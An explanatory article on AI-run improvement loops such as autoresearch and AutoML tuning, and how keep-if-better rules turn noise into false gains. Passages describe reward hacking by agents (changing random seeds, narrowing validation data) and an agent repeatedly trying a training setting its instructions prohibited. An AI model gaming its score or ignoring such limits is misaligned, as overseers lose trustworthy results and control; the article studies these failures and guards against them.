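# Automated improvement loops that cannot accept a null result

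## What an improvement loop is, and how "no change" becomes a failure

An improvement loop is a procedure that repeatedly proposes a change to a model, a program or an agent, measures the changed version, and decides whether to keep it. Engineers have long tuned software this way by hand, but AI agents now run the whole cycle, often overnight and unattended. Anthropic, for example, runs teams of agents in parallel on problems in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend.

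Sometimes the correct conclusion of such a search is a null result, meaning that a change, or the whole search, brought no detectable improvement. Some loops have no rule for accepting this result, and others count it as a failure. Such a loop tends to keep changes that only looked better by chance, report effects that do not exist, or raise the score in ways that defeat its purpose.

### Autoresearch

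The best-known loop of this kind is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founding employees, released in March 2026. As Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, puts it, the idea is to give an agent "a small but real LLM training setup" (an LLM is a large language model) and let it experiment through the night. Three files matter:

- `prepare.py` downloads the data and contains the code that scores a model. Nobody edits it during a run.
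- `train.py`, about 630 lines long, contains the model and the code that trains it. The agent edits this file and no other.
- `program.md` contains the agent's instructions in plain English. The human edits this one.

One turn of the loop goes as follows.

1. The agent changes something in `train.py`, such as the learning rate or the number of layers, and commits the edit to git, a system that stores successive versions of code.
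2. It trains the model for five minutes.
3. It reads one number from the output, the validation bits per byte. This is roughly how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text held back from training, so lower is better.
4. If the number fell, the edit stays and the next experiment starts from it. If the number is the same or worse, the agent resets the code to where it was.
5. The agent returns to step 1.

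Every run takes five minutes, so the agent compares large and small models on equal time and completes about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night.

The version of `train.py` now in use is the *incumbent*, and the edited version proposed to replace it is the *candidate*. The held-back text is the *evaluation set*, and scores on it determine which changes stay. Step 4 is the *acceptance rule*. Autoresearch uses the simplest one, *keep-if-better*, which replaces the incumbent with any candidate that has a better measured score, however small the margin.

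The instructions soften that rule slightly. A copy of `program.md` in a public adaptation, also named *autoresearch*, tells the agent that a gain of 0.001 is probably not worth twenty lines of ugly code, and that an unchanged score with much simpler code is worth keeping. So an unchanged score can count as a success, but only if the candidate still replaces the incumbent.

The same copy introduces the experiments with the words "LOOP FOREVER" and forbids the agent to ask whether it has reached a good stopping point. An agent that runs out of ideas should "think harder", reread the files, combine earlier near-misses or try something more radical. A second adaptation, *autoresearch (Apple Silicon)*, has a shorter version of the order, and Verdent, a company that sells coding agents, quotes the longer wording as Karpathy's own. However, Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, cites an analyst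 who says the instructions include a criterion for when the agent should stop looping and report. The analyst may have meant the five-minute limit, but that limit ends one experiment and the loop continues.

Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces the repository's chart of an early session, titled "83 Experiments, 15 Kept Improvements". The first item on the kept list is "baseline", the unedited script, so there seem to be fourteen actual changes. One of them, "add 5% warmup", makes the learning rate climb gradually at the start of training.

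Karpathy reported that the gain from the warmup failed to reproduce in a later session, and that random seed 137 did not help there either. A seed fixes the random numbers that a training run uses, so a gain from changing it is close to pure luck. adlrocha quotes Karpathy's comment that "These things are fragile" in the newsletter *Auto-research*.

The warmup was not necessarily a *false acceptance*, meaning a change that the loop kept although true performance did not rise. The later session started from a script that already included several of the earlier gains, and a warmup may help one configuration but not another. Finding out would require running the old script many times with the warmup and many times without it. The loop never does this because it scores each candidate only once.

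There is also decent evidence that autoresearch finds real gains. Karpathy left an agent to tune a small model for two days, and it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. VentureBeat reported that applying all of them to a larger model cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The larger model wasn't used to choose the changes, so luck is a poor explanation for the overall speedup. But the speedup doesn't show that each of the 20 changes was a real gain, because a combination of 15 real gains and five useless changes would also reduce the time.

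### Three outcomes that look alike in the log

Autoresearch labels every experiment "keep", "discard" or "crash". "Discard" covers many kinds of outcome, and people who read that a loop "found nothing" often treat three different situations as one.

One kind of null result is evidence of no improvement. It requires a test good enough that a worthwhile gain would probably have shown up. For example, if someone runs the incumbent and the candidate thirty times each and the averages agree closely, with little uncertainty left over, that is evidence that the candidate offers no worthwhile gain.

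Another is a test too weak to detect a real improvement. Suppose repeated runs of one script have a standard deviation of 0.002 bits per byte, and a candidate truly improves the score by 0.001 (both figures are invented). With one run of each, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.002 × √2, or about 0.0028. If the scores follow a bell curve, the better script will look worse about 36% of the time. The agent then discards a real improvement and logs it the same way as an idea with no merit. A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a real improvement of a given size. Keep-if-better on single runs has little power to detect small gains, which are mostly what remain once a system is well tuned.

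In other cases, the search never runs properly because the candidate runs out of memory, contains a bug, or trains too slowly to finish. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), which extends Karpathy's design, the system automatically reverted 4 of 21 iterations in one run because the agent had chosen configurations that ran out of memory. Those reverts are not evidence about whether the ideas were good. Autoresearch has a "crash" label for such cases, but the agent treats a run that exceeds ten minutes as a failure, then discards and reverts it, so a promising idea with a slow implementation can be recorded as a bad one. Summaries make failed ideas and failed runs even harder to tell apart. VentureBeat reported that 26 of one user's 35 overnight experiments on a Mac Mini "failed or crashed", which doesn't show how many ideas were properly tested.

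These differences matter because the log is also the agent's memory. An agent that reads "discard" as "does not work" will avoid an idea that it never properly tested. An agent can also keep returning to an idea it should avoid. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, the agent tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times, although its instructions prohibited it.

### Four places where a null result turns into a failure

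Autoresearch handles a null result from a single edit reasonably, by reverting the edit. But scores vary between runs, so some worthless edits score better by luck, and a long search with nothing to find will still usually keep something. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the pattern's success to a reward signal that is "scalar and unambiguous", since the validation loss either decreased or did not. Whether the loss decreased is unambiguous, but one run isn't enough to tell whether the edit caused the decrease.

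The rule also shapes what the agent tries. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a loop that compares each result with a current "champion", its word for the incumbent, and commits or discards the change. The paper's own assessment is that this rule imposes greedy hill-climbing, in which each step has to improve the result immediately, and that the effect shows in the kinds of hypotheses the agent went on to propose. If an idea needs two edits to improve the result, the loop will discard it after the first.

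Who applies the rule, and to which data, also matters. According to *ConflictGuide* (2026), the agent in Karpathy's version interprets the output and performs the keep or reset itself, and the loop focuses on the validation score it sees during the search. *ConflictGuide* gives those decisions to a separate controller and runs its final evaluation on data the agent could not use during the search. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio et al., 2026) also holds back a test set. Its system builds medical-imaging models from clinicians' requests and accepts only strict improvements on the validation data. It uses the test set once, after the last round, and its instructions forbid further tuning if the result looks bad.

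**The stopping rule.** An agent told never to stop never gets to report "nothing more to find here", which is a null result about the whole search. Only the human, who is asleep, can end the search. Zhao and colleagues borrowed much of Karpathy's wording but set a limit of 30 rounds. Their methods section lets the agent stop after 15, although the instruction file they print forbids stopping before the limit. Before finishing, the agent must check that the log has at least one row marked "keep". The first working run always gets that mark, so a search that improves nothing can still finish within the rules by handing over the baseline.

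A stopping rule can also favor positive results. *PaperClaw* (2026), a system for autonomous research, ends its loop early when it judges that it has "enough for a paper" and otherwise continues until its budget runs out. It sets the success criterion for each hypothesis in advance, which is a safeguard, but that criterion is a statistically reliable improvement on the main metric. If it also uses that criterion to decide whether it has enough for a paper, it can stop early only when it finds an improvement.

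An improvement loop can be designed to accept a negative result. *AutoResearch* (2026), a separate system despite the name, sets a target for each task beforehand. On a standard task, predicting who survived the Titanic, accuracy rose from 0.822 to 0.843 against a target of 0.830, and the system rated the direction worth scaling up. On another task, classifying tweets about disasters, the gains shrank below the target, and the system ended the work and kept the negative result.

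The **reward** is whatever counts as success for the agent, whether a training signal or a goal in its instructions. In the autoresearch adaptations, the goal is to "get the lowest val_bpb". An agent that correctly establishes that the incumbent can't be improved has achieved nothing by that standard. If it runs out of honest ideas, its only remaining option is *reward hacking*, which means raising the score in ways that defeat its purpose. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) gives two familiar examples from loops with a single score, changing the random seed and narrowing the data used for validation. Autoresearch guards against narrowing the data by telling the agent not to change `prepare.py`, and *ConflictGuide* protects the evaluation more firmly with a separate controller. Both measures make cheating harder, but neither rewards the agent for correctly reporting "no improvement".

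Even a loop that tests every change fairly can leave null results out of what it reports. In autoresearch, this is partly an unintended effect of how it records attempts. The agent resets the code after each failed edit, and its instructions tell it to leave the results log out of git. The local log lists every attempt, but the git history contains only the changes the agent kept. Anyone who learns about a session from that history sees a selection much like the one that *publication bias* produces in journals, where null results go unpublished.

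Commentators can then read too much into which changes were kept. Tan captioned the chart of 83 experiments "Every green dot helped. Every gray dot was correctly discarded." The chart supports neither claim. The green dots include the warmup that later failed to reproduce, and because each idea was run only once, we can't tell how many of the gray dots were small real gains that happened to score badly in their single five-minute run.

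### A machine that does nothing by default

A self-improving system can be designed to favour staying as it is. The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, favours this about as strongly as possible. *Gödel Machines* defines it as a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful.

The initial program contains axioms that describe the hardware, the program itself, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, which formally defines what the machine should achieve. It also contains a proof searcher. Schmidhuber's later survey, *2006* (2007), explains that the searcher systematically generates pairs of proofs and programs until it finds a pair whose proof shows that running the program would rewrite the software and increase utility. Until then, the machine keeps running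 its existing code.

A Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is better than its current state and also better than continuing to search for a different rewrite, which is why Schmidhuber can call the result globally optimal, with no local maxima. Under keep-if-better, a candidate needs only one favourable number. A Gödel machine needs no special provision for a null result, because it makes no change without a proof.

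Requiring a proof makes the machine pass over the many useful changes for which nobody could find one. Nobody has built a full version, and it is hard to see how one would prove from axioms that a 5% warmup helps a language model. The guarantee also depends on the axioms being correct, so a wrong description of the environment could yield a valid proof of a harmful rewrite.

A loop can keep the same default without proofs by requiring statistical evidence instead. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that works on its own code at night and keeps an edit only when its tests clearly favour it. The paper reports six nights across three model sizes, and the agent kept an edit on one of them. Five tests came out clearly for that edit and none against it, including tests on tasks the agent had not used before. In a final confirmation, steps in which the agent took no action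 fell by 6.3, with a standard error of 1.1. More effort does not explain the result, since that night took 15 rounds and each of the others took 18 or more.

On the other nights, the agent found the same fault, wrote edits to fix it, and withdrew them. On one of those nights, two tests gave clear evidence that the edit did harm. Overall, though, the tests on these nights had too few tasks to tell an effect from chance, so some of the discarded edits may have been good. The agent still kept its old code because none of the edits had been shown to be better.

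## How choosing among noisy scores creates false gains

A loop that keeps whatever scores higher will appear to make progress even when there is none. Suppose every candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent. Each measured score is then the same true value plus noise with a standard deviation of σ (sigma). We call σ the *noise floor*, which is how much a score varies when someone runs the same version again. Every difference between scores is luck, so every change the loop keeps is a false acceptance.

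Random variation between training runs can be larger than the effects people are looking for. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and spent weeks building new training data to raise accuracy. Then they trained one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, which here was 4.4 points with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

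### The best of many equal candidates

A single score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of several scores is usually too high. If k candidates have the same true performance and their noise follows a bell curve, the winner's score exceeds the truth by at most σ√(2 ln k) on average, where ln is the natural logarithm. To derive this, call the noise in the scores X₁ to Xₖ and the largest of these values M. Then, for any positive number t:

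1. e^(tM) is one of the terms e^(tX₁), …, e^(tXₖ), so it can't exceed their sum.
2. For bell-curve noise, each term has an average of e^(t²σ²/2). The average of e^(tM) is therefore at most k × e^(t²σ²/2).
3. The exponential curve bends upward, so e raised to the average of tM is at most the average of e^(tM).
4. Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the average of M is at most (ln k)/t + tσ²/2.
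5. This bound is lowest at t = √(2 ln k)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln k).

For independent scores, the exact average is somewhat lower than the bound:

| Candidates (k) | Average luck of the winner | Bound σ√(2 ln k) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.18σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ |
| 10,000 | 3.85σ | 4.29σ |

The false gain from picking the highest score grows slowly with the number of candidates, so searching 10,000 isn't much worse than searching 100. But ten candidates are already enough to produce an apparent gain of one and a half times the noise floor.

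Economists call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply the term to searches over prompts and programs for language models. They define it as the gap between the winner's observed score and the expected performance on fresh data of the whole procedure of tuning and then deploying. Someone deciding whether to deploy needs to know how well the chosen candidate will do on new examples. Its observed score is a fair estimate of that only if nobody used the scored examples to search.

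### Eighty-three candidates, none of them better

An improvement loop replaces the incumbent as it runs instead of picking one winner at the end, so we can also ask how many changes it keeps. Suppose there are 83 candidates, the number of experiments in the autoresearch chart, and all are exactly as good as the baseline. The loop scores the baseline once, stores that score, and keeps a candidate only if its score beats the best one stored so far.

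Counting the baseline, there are 84 scores. Since they all come from the same distribution, each of the first i scores is equally likely to be the highest of them, and the i-th score sets a new record with probability 1/i. The first candidate therefore has a 1/2 chance of being kept, the next has 1/3, and the last has 1/84. The expected number kept is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/84 = H₈₄ − 1 ≈ 4.0,

where H₈₄ is the 84th harmonic number, the sum of 1/i for i from 1 to 84.

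The loop keeps about four worthless changes. The final stored score is the highest of 84, on average 2.4σ better than the baseline's. If someone reran the final version, the expected gain would be zero.

The loop keeps nothing, which is the right outcome, only if the baseline happens to get the highest of all 84 scores. The chance of that is 1 in 84, or about 1.2%. The log of a typical run would also look quite convincing. Half of the four expected acceptances fall within the first ten candidates, and after that they become rarer and rarer, just as they would in a real search that found the easy gains first. (The actual autoresearch session kept about fourteen changes, far more than this kind of luck would normally produce, so some of its gains were almost certainly real.)

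σ doesn't appear anywhere in the count. A larger evaluation set makes the noise smaller, and so makes the false gain of 2.4σ smaller, but the loop still keeps about four worthless changes.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a real loop, in which a language model proposed changes to a program that classifies forest cover. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight candidates per round, and the loop adopted the candidate with the largest positive gain on a fixed evaluation set. The researchers then checked every adopted change on 50,000 held-out examples. Over 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples, 75 of roughly 390 adopted changes brought no improvement. With 10,000 evaluation examples, 71 of roughly 430 brought no improvement, but the loop overstated its final gain by 0.15 percentage points, down from 0.43.

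In both cases the program really improved by about seven points. Four in five adopted changes passed the held-out check, so the false acceptances mostly added useless changes to the program.

### Storing the old score or measuring it again

Some loops score the incumbent again in every round. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) calls this *re-evaluation*, as opposed to *single-evaluation*, in which the algorithm reuses the stored score. Re-evaluation limits the effect of a lucky score to one round, but it still produces false gains. If the candidates are all equal to the incumbent, each has an even chance of beating it, so the loop keeps about 41 or 42 of the 83 candidates, or slightly fewer if some scores tie. The kept changes show an average gain of 1.1σ each. Adding up these gains in the log would give about 47σ of progress, even though no candidate was better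 than the incumbent.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested a case close to this one, in which small language-model agents edited their own instructions for solving school mathematics problems. The agents' answers were partly random, and no large improvement was available. A keep-if-better rule, which scored the edits on the same 40 problems each time, kept 13 to 21 edits per run. An audit on 120 fresh problems found that 72% to 100% of the kept edits had left accuracy unchanged or lowered it. If all candidates were equally good and the loop compared each one with a stored score, it would need hundreds of thousands of candidates to keep 13, so these loops probably rescored the current instructions for each comparison.

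Storing the score causes a different problem, because a lucky incumbent blocks later candidates that really are better. Suppose the candidate from the earlier example, whose true gain is half of σ, faces a stored score 2.4σ better than the incumbent's true score. The candidate now needs 1.9σ of luck to be kept, which has about a 3% chance, compared with 64% against a fresh score for the incumbent. The loop that kept four worthless changes will therefore probably also reject the next several real improvements. If it does keep one, that candidate's score will be lucky too, so later candidates will have to beat an even better score.

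Most edits to a well-tuned system make it worse, whereas these calculations treat every candidate as equal to the incumbent. If 75 of the 83 candidates are too poor to be accepted and the other eight equal the incumbent, the expected number of false acceptances in a loop with a stored score falls only from 4.0 to 1.8. In a loop that re-evaluates the incumbent for each comparison, it falls in proportion to the number of equal candidates, from about 41 to four.

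Slightly harmful edits are more dangerous. Suppose every edit lowers true performance by σ relative to the current version. With re-evaluation, each edit still has a 24% chance of looking better, so the loop keeps about 20 of the 83 and ends up 20σ worse than it started. With a stored score, it keeps only one or two, because the performance of new candidates falls while the score they must beat does not.

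Antipov and Doerr (2024) proved a result in this direction in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*. They note that almost all earlier mathematical work on such algorithms assumed re-evaluation because researchers feared that one wrong score could do lasting harm. They studied a simple loop that mutates a string of n bits and keeps the new string if its score is at least as good as the old one's. The score is the number of ones before the first zero, and noise sometimes flips a bit just before scoring.

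Re-evaluation can severely slow the algorithm on this problem. Suppose a string starts with 60 ones, and noise flips its fifth bit while the algorithm is scoring it again. It now scores 4, so a mutated copy with only 19 leading ones can replace it, losing 41 steps of progress. With re-evaluation, the running time rises sharply once the noise rate exceeds the order of (log n)/n², whereas without it the running time stays proportional to n² even when noise affects a constant share of evaluations. For one version of the problem, Antipov and Doerr prove that the expected number of rounds stays below about 6n² even with noise in half of all evaluations.

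This doesn't mean that a loop should generally trust its first score. Antipov and Doerr explain that the algorithm recovers from a lucky score by finding a string that is truly as good as the score suggested, which works because mutations vary more than the noise does. Late in tuning a language model, the remaining gains are often smaller than the noise, so the loop may wait a very long time for such a candidate. Keeping the stored score and taking a fresh one both rely on too little evidence. A stored score tends to do better when bad candidates are the main danger, and a fresh one when only small real gains remain.

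### Selection, repetition and reuse

Sun and colleagues separate three sources of false acceptance, which call for different remedies.

**Selection within a round.** A loop that tests several candidates at once and keeps the highest scorer selects for lucky scores. If eight candidates are all exactly as good as the incumbent, and all nine versions get fresh scores, one of the candidates will score highest 8/9 of the time.

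**Repeated testing across rounds.** Even a good test makes mistakes if the loop uses it often enough. Suppose each round has one worthless candidate, fresh data, and a test that wrongly accepts 5% of such candidates. Over 83 rounds, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 1 − 0.95⁸³, or 98.6%, and the expected number is 4.15. That expected number happens to be about the same for keep-if-better with a stored score, where the rising bar makes the test gradually stricter.

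**Adaptive reuse** occurs when the loop uses results from an evaluation set to shape new candidates, then tests them on the same set. An agent might notice that a certain kind of edit scored well and propose more like it, even though the edit only suited the quirks of those examples.

Unlike adaptive reuse, selection and repetition would cause errors even with fresh data in every round. The standard remedy is to count the comparisons and require stronger evidence for each. The simplest version, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so 5% over 83 tests becomes about 0.06% for each.

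### Why counting the tests does not cure reuse

A correction for the number of tests works well when someone fixes all the candidates before looking at the evaluation set. Blum and Hardt (2015) give the standard bound in *The Ladder*. For k fixed classifiers and n examples, the probability that any measured error rate is off by more than ε is at most 2k × e^(−2ε²n). With 10,000 examples and 83 classifiers, we can be 95% confident that every score is within 2.0 percentage points of the truth. Increasing the number of classifiers to 10,000 widens the margin to only 2.5 points.

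Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how badly this can fail when earlier results shape the final candidate. They generated data with 10,000 columns of random numbers and labels that were coin flips, so no classifier could truly exceed 50% accuracy. They put 10,000 examples in a training set and another 10,000 in a holdout set. An imaginary analyst then did the following:

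1. Measure how strongly each column correlates with the labels in both sets.
2. Discard every column whose correlation is weak in either set, or has opposite signs in the two.
3. Of the rest, take the 500 columns with the strongest correlations in the training set.
4. Let these 500 columns vote on each label, and measure the accuracy of the vote on the holdout set.

The classifier scored above 63% on the holdout set but 50% on fresh data. The analyst had used the holdout set to compute 10,000 correlations and one final score. If those 10,001 questions had been fixed in advance, the final score should have been within about 2.5 points of the true accuracy, but it was off by 13. A Bonferroni correction would easily have accepted the classifier, because it assumes the questions were fixed in advance.

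The analyst checked every column against held-out data, but each column that passed agreed slightly with the holdout labels by chance, and the vote added up 500 of these small coincidences. The final classifier was built partly from noise in the holdout set, so the holdout set was no longer an independent test of it. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation, which rotates the held-out portion of the data, would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to choose the columns and to judge the result.

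*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) compares how much data an analyst needs to answer m questions accurately. If the questions are fixed in advance, the amount grows only with the logarithm of m. If the questions can depend on earlier answers, and the analyst answers each with a plain average over the data, the amount grows in proportion to m, even with only one round of choosing questions based on earlier answers.

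How much damage reuse does depends on what the loop does with the scores. Blum and Hardt describe an attack on the leaderboard of a machine-learning competition. The attacker submits k random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The false gain grows like √(k/n). If only submissions that set a new record count, the false gain grows like √((log k)/n), because there are at most about log k records, just as 83 equal candidates produced only four records. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the false gain by 10 under the attack and by about 1.4 when only records count. An agent that follows autoresearch's advice to combine earlier near-misses is unintentionally doing something closer to the attack.

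A correction has to cover every candidate the loop might have tested, but the log lists only those it did test. Suppose an agent learns from the evaluation set only whether the loop kept each change. By round 83, with four changes kept, there are about 1.7 million possible histories of keeping and discarding, and each could have led to a different 83rd candidate. An agent that sees exact scores has far more possible histories. Sun and colleagues hide the scores from the agent, which lets them use this count to build a valid acceptance test.

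Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved that no efficient algorithm can use n examples to accurately answer more than about n³ adaptively chosen questions. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions). *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) lowered the limit to about n². When the questions are fixed in advance, n examples can be enough to accurately answer a number of questions exponential in n.

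These limits describe the worst case. Hardt and Ullman's analyst tries to reconstruct the hidden examples one by one, which a tuning agent normally doesn't try to do. With 2,000 examples, n² is four million questions, and few loops will reach that number. Sun and colleagues also tried a Bonferroni-style test that ignores adaptive reuse, and it accepted no false changes in 60 runs. That result wasn't guaranteed, and with 2,000 examples the test was so strict that the program improved by only 2.4 points instead of seven. But the lack of false acceptances suggests that selection and repetition caused most of those in the experiment, and that reuse often does less harm than the theory allows.

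### How much data a one-point gain needs

Stricter tests reject more luck, but they also reject more real gains unless the loop collects more data. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use the standard formula for comparing two training recipes. To detect a true difference Δ with 90% power, in a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, each recipe needs about

2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

training runs. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 1.28 from the 90% power. With their σ of 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points needs about 11 runs per recipe, and a difference of 3.2 points needs about 40. They could afford neither. A one-point gain would need about 400 runs per recipe, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

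Often the two versions already exist and the only question is which one answers more test items correctly. Training noise then drops out, and what remains is the luck of which items are in the evaluation set. Suppose both versions get about 70% right. If each answers its own separate sample of items, detecting a one-point gain takes about 44,000 items per version. It is much cheaper to give both the same items and look only at those where exactly one of them is right. If that happens on a fraction d of the items, the test needs about

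d × ((1.96 + 1.28)/Δ)²

items. For d = 10% and a one-point gain, this is about 10,500. Pairing helps because items that both versions find easy, or both find hard, no longer add noise. Blum and Hardt chose paired tests for competition entries for the same reason.

More test items can't replace more training runs, however. If the loop retrains the model for every candidate, a million test items will measure one training run very precisely but won't show whether the edit or the random seed changed the score. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the sampling error of a 1,000-item test at ±3.4 points and found that training noise was about twice as large.

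### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Suppose a loop has 2,000 evaluation items instead of 10,500, and a candidate truly improves accuracy by one point. With d at 10%, the measured difference has a standard error of 0.71 points. A measured gain must be at least 1.4 points to be significant in the paired test, so the test detects the improvement only 29% of the time. The rest of the time, the log records no significant effect.

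Low power also inflates the gains that pass. Because a measured gain must exceed 1.4 points to pass, those that do average 1.8 points, nearly twice the true improvement. The winner's curse therefore applies even when a change really works.

*Equivalence testing* can support the conclusion that a change makes no difference worth having. The tester first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, such as one point. The starting assumption is that the true difference is at least that large, in either direction, and the data have to rule this out. The tester computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference and declares the versions equivalent if the whole interval lies within the margin. The 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, each with a 5% error rate. Drug regulators use the same reasoning to decide whether a generic medicine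 matches the original.

The following invented results use a margin of one point and the same 10% rate of disagreement:

| Test items | Measured gain | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | +0.2 | −1.0 to +1.4 | Undecided |
| 10,500 | +0.2 | −0.3 to +0.7 | No difference worth having |
| 10,500 | +1.2 | +0.7 to +1.7 | A real gain, though perhaps below one point |
| 40,000 | +0.5 | +0.2 to +0.8 | A real gain, but too small to matter |

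A keep-if-better rule would accept the candidate in every row. A significance test would find no significant difference in either of the top two rows, although only the larger test gives evidence for a null result. The bottom row shows that a difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin.

With 2,000 items, the interval extends almost 1.2 points on either side of the measured gain, so it can't fit inside a one-point margin even if the two versions score exactly the same. A loop with that evaluation set could never show that a candidate made no difference. With 10,500 items, two truly equal versions would pass the equivalence test about 89% of the time.

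## Tuning by AutoML, and how often it ends worse than the default

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that makes choices a practitioner would otherwise make by trial and error. It searches over model types, settings such as the learning rate, and sometimes the *architecture*, or layout, of a neural network. It trains a model for each configuration, scores it on data held out from training, and returns the configuration with the best score.

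AutoML tuning is an improvement loop that tries many candidate configurations, often hundreds, and always returns a winner. Its null result is to keep the default, the configuration the user would have had without any search. A plain search keeps the default only if the default scores highest, which rarely happens when hundreds of candidates are about as good.

### What overtuning means

A search can find a good configuration and then replace it with a worse one that scored higher by luck. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this *overtuning* and define it formally. Let λₜ* be the incumbent after t configurations, which is the one with the lowest error on the evaluation set so far. Let test(λ) be a configuration's true error on new data. Then

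overtuning = test(λₜ*) − min{test(λ₁*), …, test(λₜ*)},

which is how much worse the current incumbent is than the best incumbent the search has had. To compare different tasks, they divide this by the largest true improvement that any incumbent achieved:

relative overtuning = overtuning / (test(λ₁*) − min{test(λ₁*), …, test(λₜ*)}).

Suppose the default has a true error of 20%, a later incumbent has 16%, and the search ends on a configuration with 17%. Overtuning is one percentage point, and relative overtuning is 0.25 because the search lost one of the four points it had gained. If the search ends on a configuration with 21% instead, relative overtuning is 1.25. Any value above 1 means the user would have done better to keep the default. Schneider and colleagues call such cases severe.

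A winner's score can overstate its performance on new data without any overtuning. In one of their examples, the first configuration has an error of 30% on the evaluation set and 40% on new data, and the second has 20% and 35%. The gap between the two errors grew from 10 points to 15, but the search still chose the configuration that does better on new data. Low overtuning doesn't guarantee a good result, because a search that tries only one configuration can't overtune, however bad that configuration is.

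### How often it happens

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs, covering linear models, decision trees, neural networks and other methods. The runs used either random search or a fixed grid of configurations that the researchers could treat as random search. Every configuration had scores on both the evaluation set and separate test data, so the researchers could track the true error as the incumbent changed.

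About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the available gain. About 10% ended worse than the default or the first configuration tried.

That 10% leaves out many of the runs that matter most here. The researchers excluded the 38.5% of runs in which no incumbent improved the test score by even 0.001, because the formula would divide by almost zero. The severe cases are therefore about 6% of all runs, plus an unknown number of the excluded ones. In the excluded runs, there was almost no improvement to find, so keeping the default was roughly the right answer, and any noticeable overtuning would have left the user worse off than at the start.

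The starting point was also often easy to beat. At least three of the collections included explicit defaults, but in two of these the researchers removed the defaults and compared the winner with the first random configuration. A sensible default is usually better than a random draw, so tuning may end worse than a real default more often than these figures suggest. However, the test scores are also noisy, and taking the lowest of several noisy test errors makes the best earlier incumbent look better than it was, which exaggerates overtuning.

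The amount of overtuning varied a lot between collections. Small neural networks tuned on four regression datasets showed almost no overtuning. In two other collections, more than half of the runs overtuned and more than 15% did so severely.

One of those two came from an experiment by Nagler and colleagues (2024) that varied several factors systematically. It combined four learning algorithms, three performance metrics, three dataset sizes, four ways of splitting the data and ten datasets, with ten repetitions of each combination. That makes 14,400 runs, each with 500 random configurations. Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these runs, and its coefficients translate into the following odds:

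| Change | Odds of overtuning multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees (CatBoost) instead of a linear model | 5.0 |
| A neural network instead of a linear model | 3.3 |
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | 0.53 |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of one held-out split | 0.75 |
| Five repeats of five-fold cross-validation instead of one held-out split | 0.62 |

Longer searches also overtuned more often, although the effect levelled off after about three quarters of the budget. These findings are rough guides, since the analysis was exploratory and did not account for interactions between the factors.

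*Bayesian optimization* fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next configuration. Two Bayesian optimization tools overtuned slightly more often than random search, but when they did, the overtuning was about a quarter smaller. One of them also found configurations that did better on new data.

### Random search as a test of architecture search

Researchers knew about the problem long before they had a formal measure of it. In 1997, Andrew Ng pointed out that the model with the lowest error on held-out data may not have the lowest true error. Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed on synthetic data that continued tuning can improve the held-out score while worsening performance on new data. Their evidence from real data was more limited. A flexible method with many settings sometimes beat a simpler one on the data used for tuning but lost to it on the test data.

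Architecture search later raised the related question of whether elaborate search methods did better than chance. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends comparing them with two baselines, random sampling and random search. Random sampling draws one architecture and returns it, so its expected performance is the average of the search space. Random search draws many, scores each one, and returns the best. A method that can't beat random sampling has gained nothing by searching. If it beats random sampling but not random search, trying many candidates helped, but its strategy for choosing them didn't.

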